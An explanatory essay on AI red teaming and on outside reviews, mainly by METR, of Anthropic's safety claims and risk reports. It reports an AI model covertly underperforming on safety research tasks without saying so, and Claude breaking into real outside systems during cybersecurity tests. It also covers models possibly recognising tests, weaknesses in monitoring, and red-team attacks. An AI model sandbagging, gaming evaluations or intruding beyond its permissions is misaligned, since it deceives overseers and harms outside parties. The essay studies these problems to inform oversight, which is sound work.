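Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed described red teams that started work only after developers had built the software, and four described red teams that started just before release. Fixing a serious problem that late means redoing expensive work, so managers have a reason not to want the red team to find one. Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win, to avoid "a lot of potential trouble later on."

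Testers of an AI weather service got into the system through a back door and paused the sensors that supplied its data. They also produced fake reports of weather disasters, which their leaders at first thought might attract attention on social media. Once the leaders understood what the attacks implied, they angrily ordered the testers to stop. The blue team could not fix the flaw because it lay in the system's basic architecture, and according to one of the testers, the leaders wanted the blue team to win.

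Other organisations accepted the results but set the team a very small task. Ren and colleagues call this "mediocracy", meaning doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would use them. At a social media company, four people divided such a list among themselves and discussed little else. Checking for listed words doesn't establish whether a product is safe. An engineer at an e-commerce company explained that regulators punish the worst offender, so the company aimed to be the second worst.

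Red teams can also fail when they know the system or its makers too well. One researcher observed that testers who knew how developers had trained a model looked for faults in places the developers had already defended. A manager elsewhere told testers to skip any attack described online, assuming that engineers would have fixed it, when a red team should check such assumptions.

These stories come from a small group in one country, where government lists of sensitive words shape some of the testing. Each also rests on one person's memory, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. The interviews show how such pressure works, but not how common it is at Chinese companies or anywhere else. The late start is not unique to China. Most of the practitioners in Singh and colleagues' study thought red teaming worked best shortly before release, after other checks, when everyone knows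 what the product is for. That timing makes sense for attacking the product, but it is bad for questioning whether the company should have built it.

The testers' position limits what they can recommend. Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal team may never propose blocking a release because of its conflicting interests, while an external team may propose it but usually has no power to enforce it. According to military doctrine, a red team should not have that power. But it should be able to take the recommendation to whoever decides, and few of these testers seem to have had a reliable way to do that.

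### What becomes of the findings

Companies rarely told the consultants in Singh and colleagues' study how the results were used. One consultant learned only that the developer might use the team's prompts to update its safety filters. He thought the developer might also change its content policy, but he never found out whether it did either. A cybersecurity specialist called red teaming "kind of a waste of time" at companies with no process for acting on the findings.

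Even a willing company may find it hard to act on a red team's findings. Retraining a large model cost millions of dollars, so one auditor expected findings to lead to smaller adjustments at most. A researcher who trained models said that people like her know how to reduce a harm but do not control how customers use the model, and that the people who control its use cannot change how it was made.

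One shocking answer is also weak grounds for a new policy. A tester whom the researchers call Paras said that usually someone finds an odd result, colleagues look for more like it, and the company then has to agree on what to call the problem and measure how often it occurs. He compared red teaming to a rapid Covid test, where a positive result probably means you have the disease but a negative one does not mean you are well. Developers who announce that a red team has tested a model have therefore said very little about its safety unless they also report how hard the team looked and what it found.

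Feffer and colleagues drafted a list of questions that would make the follow-up to a red-team exercise easier to check. Before the exercise, the organisers should state how much risk they would accept. Afterwards, they should say who is responsible for each correction and how to tell whether it worked. Gerber's written reasons for rejected findings would serve the same purpose.

### Testing the model or questioning the project

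In their 2025 paper, Majumdar and colleagues argue that the problems with red teaming begin with the choice of what to test. They think red teams should ask what an organisation did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real conditions. Searching a finished model for faults answers only part of that question. They propose red teaming at two levels. Micro-level red teaming examines the model for the limits of its abilities, unusual cases and risks that could appear in use. Macro-level red teaming challenges the whole project at seven stages, from the first idea to the system's shutdown.

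Suppose a hypothetical assistant tells a city's residents which benefits they can claim. A micro-level team holds 1,000 test conversations with it, trying to extract other people's files, asking for help hiding income and posing questions that mix two languages. The assistant invents a deadline for appeals in 30 of them. Engineers then connect it to the official database of rules, and when the team repeats the test, the assistant invents a deadline in 2 conversations.

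A macro-level team would question the project as follows:

| Stage | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Does the office need AI for this? | Most callers only want to know how their claim is progressing, which an ordinary web page could show |
| Design | What will people do with a wrong answer? | Residents who hear that they are ineligible may never apply, so there will be no decision to appeal against |
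| Data | Which past cases did the developers use? | They included decisions that a tribunal later overturned |
| Development | What outside software does the assistant need? | It uses a free translation program that nobody maintains |
| Deployment | What happens if one part fails? | Without the database, the assistant answers from memory and does not say so |
| Maintenance | Who will notice when it is out of date? | The rules change every April, and nobody has the job of retesting it |
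| Retirement | What must the office keep? | Residents may need old conversations for appeals, but the supplier plans to delete them |

Each team's findings create work for the other. The micro-level team should repeat its 1,000 conversations the day after the rules change in April. If the assistant handles 20,000 conversations a month, a failure rate of 2 in 1,000 means that about 40 residents a month will hear a false deadline. The macro-level team can ask whether the office accepts that and how it will find those people. The most valuable finding is probably the one about the web page, which no amount of testing the finished assistant would have revealed.

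Majumdar and colleagues argue for macro-level review but do not test it, and they describe no project that it improved. They admit that methods from computer security may not transfer well to AI. Singh and colleagues also want red teams to examine the organisation as well as the model, but their support is not independent, because ARVA, which helped to run the Singh study, includes two of the Majumdar paper's three authors. A red team that reviews contracts, data, software and staffing at seven stages could also have too much to do and become a second management, with little distance from the decisions it is supposed to challenge.

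### The case for testing models

Developers have good reasons to concentrate on the model. Thousands of products may use the same model, and a correction to it can reach them all. The developer cannot examine the idea behind each product and often does not know what customers will build. Tests of a model are also fairly easy to repeat, as in the benefits example, so a developer can check whether a correction worked and whether the fault has returned in the next version.

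A thorough review of seven stages could also easily take longer than the time between model releases. Anthropic, for example, published system cards for two successive versions of its leading model about ten weeks apart. Even ordinary red teaming was so slow and expensive that one developer's team in Singh and colleagues' study carried it out in full only for major releases.

Model-level tests also reveal real faults, and they can lead to clearer recommendations than most reviews of a project's assumptions. In 2022, DeepMind's researchers used automated attacks on a chatbot and discovered that its training data contained the same offensive joke hundreds of times. They recommended removing the joke.

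Microsoft's red team gives the broadest account by a developer in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2025). The report supports testing finished products rather than the model alone. In a video-processing application, for example, the team found that outdated ordinary software had left a well-known security hole. Someone who only typed prompts into the model would probably have missed it. Majumdar and colleagues cite the same report when they complain that testers neglect the systems around a model. Microsoft's practice falls between their two levels because it covers the whole product, but mostly after it is built.

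Other developers have also reported limits in their tests. Anthropic found that some of its paid crowdworkers saved time by reusing a template, asking for an insult for one group after another with little thought about whether the attack was useful. In 2024 it added that public exercises tend to reveal general types of harm and rarely examine a high-risk area in depth. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, which draws on 22 interviews with people who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets, stresses that the choice of dataset determines what an evaluation covers. If the dataset has no questions about appeal deadlines, repeating the test will not show whether the assistant gets them right.

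The reply therefore justifies testing models on every release, but not stopping there. A model's developer can test each version and have someone challenge its reasons for releasing the major ones. The city office can question its own project, including whether residents want a chatbot, before it signs a contract and again when something important changes, rather than every ten weeks.

### Models as red teamers

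Automation makes frequent testing practical, but the people in these studies did not trust it much. Eleven of Ren and colleagues' participants had high hopes for automated tools but avoided relying on them because the tools were inaccurate or did not suit their work. An exception was a participant who used ChatGPT to produce many versions of scraped misinformation, which helped a small red team take the lead against a larger blue team. The interviews were about much weaker models than today's, and automated attackers are now a routine part of developers' safety tests.

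An industry practitioner in Singh and colleagues' study asked how anyone could know that a model acting as a red team was doing its job. Checking the results of reported attacks gives a partial answer. For example, if the model reports that it has encrypted the files on a test computer, someone can look at the files. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model that finds no way in may not have made a serious attempt.

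Adversarial review is hard to check, because a model that raises no objection to a safety argument may have found it sound, missed the flaw or held back. The last is a real possibility, since OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research than on matched tasks presented as capabilities work, without saying so. A developer that wants a model to review its reasoning could first plant known errors in old safety arguments and count how many the model reports. It should also vary how it describes the task, in case the description affects how hard the model tries.

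## Independent reviews of AI developers' safety claims

Some AI developers now write down why they believe their models are safe enough to use and let outsiders look for mistakes in the argument. Engineers call such an argument a safety case when it is structured and backed by evidence. Reviewing one is the closest AI equivalent of the promoter's written objections in Rome, because the reviewer examines the developer's reasons as well as the model. The *Updates* page of METR, an AI evaluator, lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

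### The argument in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, runs to 186 pages and covers February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" for "misalignment in high-stakes settings", where a model given important work could pursue aims its developer never intended and cause a catastrophe.

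Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about the risk from misaligned models. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", so they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. Three claims concern the models' inclinations. Anthropic expects little harm from known misalignment or from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and it thinks severe, unknown misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Two more concern safeguards, such as monitoring the models' work inside the company, which Anthropic thinks would probably prevent a catastrophe. The last two are that Anthropic has considered the right dangers and that deliberately engineered misalignment poses little risk.

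A hospital might defend leaving a night porter alone near the drugs cupboard in much the same way, by arguing that he has no key, that he is honest, and that a camera would catch him. The hospital could be wrong about one of these points and still lose no drugs.

Anthropic's evidence about its models' inclinations is mixed. It argues that severe, unknown misalignment is very unlikely, citing experience with earlier models, training that researchers designed to go wrong, the way it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. But it says that the training designed to go wrong and the way it trained these models make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

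### Why METR agreed

On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training.

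The difference matters because limits on capability disappear as developers train better models. Anthropic released Fable and Mythos 5.2 less than three weeks after the review came out, so METR's agreement about the July models offers little reassurance about their successors.

The reviewers also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They argued that a test is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably have passed it too. They did not claim that the models were misaligned.

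METR had raised a similar problem before. In its March review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the alignment assessment's sensitivity, or how likely it was to catch a misaligned model. The doubt remained seven months later. Anthropic may have tried hard to resolve it, but nobody yet knows how to build a test that a capable and deceptive model could not pass. Anthropic could move forward with its models despite this doubt, whereas a cause for sainthood in Rome could not move forward while the consultors thought a difficulty unanswered.

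Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither, and METR changed no conclusions after hearing the company's comments. The public version of the risk report omitted examples from the internal version that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It was already public that in March a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

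### A conclusion without adequate evidence

METR's May review covered a different danger, that Claude Opus 4.6 might cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic rated this risk very low, partly because of a survey about how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was small and poorly framed, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

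METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field, suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough. This is a good argument for using reviewers who can run their own tests. A reviewer with only the risk report would have had to either trust a weak survey or reject a conclusion that was probably correct.

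The review seems to have improved the report. METR assessed the original and then wrote an updated review, expecting Anthropic to make similar changes to the public version. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence.

### The November assessment

METR had much better access for its next assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers, test scores and the use of AI.

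METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

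METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the assessment. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster, which is a plausible reason. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust METR's judgment about what that evidence shows.

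On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording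 was defensible, but it did not show how close the estimate was to two, and only someone with the private version could have noticed this.

Anthropic gave a partial answer on 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale. It said it had based its conclusion that it had met the threshold on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This statement came five days after METR's assessment, though the timing alone doesn't show that METR prompted it. Anthropic accepted that it had met the threshold, but not that the July models might have crossed it. If METR's estimate is right, the limits on capability that persuaded its October reviewers are disappearing about twice as fast as they used to.

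### Reviewers inside the company

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, announced an alignment stress-testing team to look for ways the company's alignment methods and evaluations could fail. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with two reviews, one by METR and an internal one by Hubinger and Daniel Ziegler. The stress-testing team and METR could both read the text that Anthropic redacted from the public version, and Anthropic (2025) asked them to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic edited the report after receiving their reviews.

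The team was still reviewing such reports in early 2026, when Anthropic shared a draft of its Opus 4.6 review with METR (METR, 2026). The team's role since then is less clear. The August report's section on misalignment includes a review by Claude but has no heading for one by the team. The report also announces changes to governance and review, so Anthropic may have changed the arrangement, or it may have kept the team's review separate, as it did in 2025.

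Internal reviewers can see unfinished work and know whom to ask about it, but they are less independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, which rules out employees even when their reviews are honest.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it would use safety cases and require an internal review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The first review is especially valuable because a model can do damage inside a company long before customers see it. Scheduling the reviews also prevents managers from putting them off until after the launch. How much the reviews constrain OpenAI will depend on whether the reviewers report to the people who want to launch the model, and on whether an unanswered objection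 holds the model back.

### Payment, access and publication

METR is more financially independent of the organizations it reviews than most military red teams are. It is funded mainly by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But it does use large amounts of free computing from AI developers, provided as tokens, the units in which they charge for using a model.

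The consulting firm Accenture, Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to red-team its newest models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic said the money should come from a pooled fund or the government, but that neither source exists yet.

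| Reviewer | Who pays | What reaches the public | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2026 | METR's donors | The full review, though Anthropic could have vetoed it | About three months after the date it assesses |
| METR, November 2026 | METR's donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | The conclusions, without most of the evidence METR found most informative | Almost four months after the date of the July models |
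| Stress-testing team, October 2025 | Anthropic | A review published with the company's report | After Anthropic had released the models |
| Accenture, from September 2026 | Anthropic | No standard yet for what it must report | Covers Anthropic's newest models |

Anthropic was already using or selling the models when the METR and stress-testing reviews in the table appeared, so it did not have to answer them before a release.

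In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not independent enough either. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Such ties may well soften a reviewer's tone. METR still called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, but nobody can tell what a reviewer without them would have added.

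Gyges's objection about power is harder to answer, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. In October 2026 the company gave six METR employees laptops, offices and access to internal tools, roughly matching what its own risk-assessment staff have. Under the new terms, quoted in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic gave up its veto and may demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data or the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. These terms protect dissent better than the earlier ones. In the November assessment, which began before the announcement, Anthropic could still redact any non-public information.

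### Should a review be binding?

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank can't make its examiners leave, and their regulator can give the bank orders. METR has no such authority, and the companies have only pledged to work with outside evaluators, in an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

The case for binding review starts with developers' incentives. A company that delays a model for six months may lose customers to a rival, while much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so its managers are badly placed to decide when the evidence of safety is good enough. Anthropic's own rules also constrain it less than they once did. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays the complaint of Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that the company abandoned its unilateral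 commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that risks were under control. Calvin also objects that a separate compliance framework contains no binding rules on using models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends both decisions as necessary for flexibility.

The argument for flexibility is fair while the science is so poor. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. No settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. An AI reviewer with a veto would often have only a personal judgment to enforce, whereas a bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum. Irene Solaiman,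 the policy chief of Hugging Face, makes the related point that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

METR's reviews show how hard it would be to write a binding rule. METR accepted in May, October and November that the risk was low, but said in May and October that the evidence didn't establish this. A rule that let reviewers block a model only for being too dangerous would not have blocked any of the models in these reviews. A rule that required them to block a model when the evidence was inadequate would have made METR block Opus 4.6, even though it considered that model's risk from automated research very low. The stricter rule might still be right for the most capable models, since misjudging their risk could do irreversible harm, but it would also stop some safe models because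 their developers made a poor case for them.

Developers would also have a reason to hide things from a reviewer with a veto. The military avoids a similar problem by limiting red teams to giving advice, which keeps planners from bargaining with their critics. METR depends on developers' staff to answer questions freely and hand over internal documents. A law could compel a company to produce documents, but it would do less to make an engineer mention a worry nobody had asked about.

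A less drastic rule would require the developer to publish the reviewer's main objections and its answers before each major release, and a senior executive to sign the decision to go ahead. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to explain in October why it trusted an alignment assessment that METR thought might miss a serious problem. It could have answered that the models were too weak to exploit the gap, which was METR's own view, and then said at what level of capability that answer would no longer hold. METR's staff are already inside the company, so they could raise such objections before a release instead of three months later. Only a law, or a contract that the developer could not cancel at will, would guarantee that this continued when acting on the objections would cost the developer money.

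### When the developer supplies the evidence

A developer that chooses the evidence for a review has an incentive to present its best case, so a flaw the reviewer finds in that evidence is usually real. The reviewer's agreement is less informative, because information the reviewer never saw could undermine it. METR's criticisms of Anthropic are therefore more useful to an outsider than its agreement, except where the agreement is based on METR's own tests.

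Most of these reviews also concern one developer that volunteered for them. A company that refused all outside review would have no published criticism from reviewers, and might look better than one that had allowed five reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a wider pilot that METR ran on the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had to approve the release of their non-public information, although METR said that, except where noted, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions.

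Evidence can also be incomplete when nobody intends to hide anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of records. Staff noticed them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

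This is some of the best evidence that outside review makes a developer check its own work more carefully, though Anthropic might eventually have found the missing records without it. It also casts some doubt on the earlier reviews. METR had published two assessments of the risks from Opus 4.6, in March and May, before Anthropic discovered the January break-in. An evaluator who received only the records from the first search would have had little way to know that any were missing.
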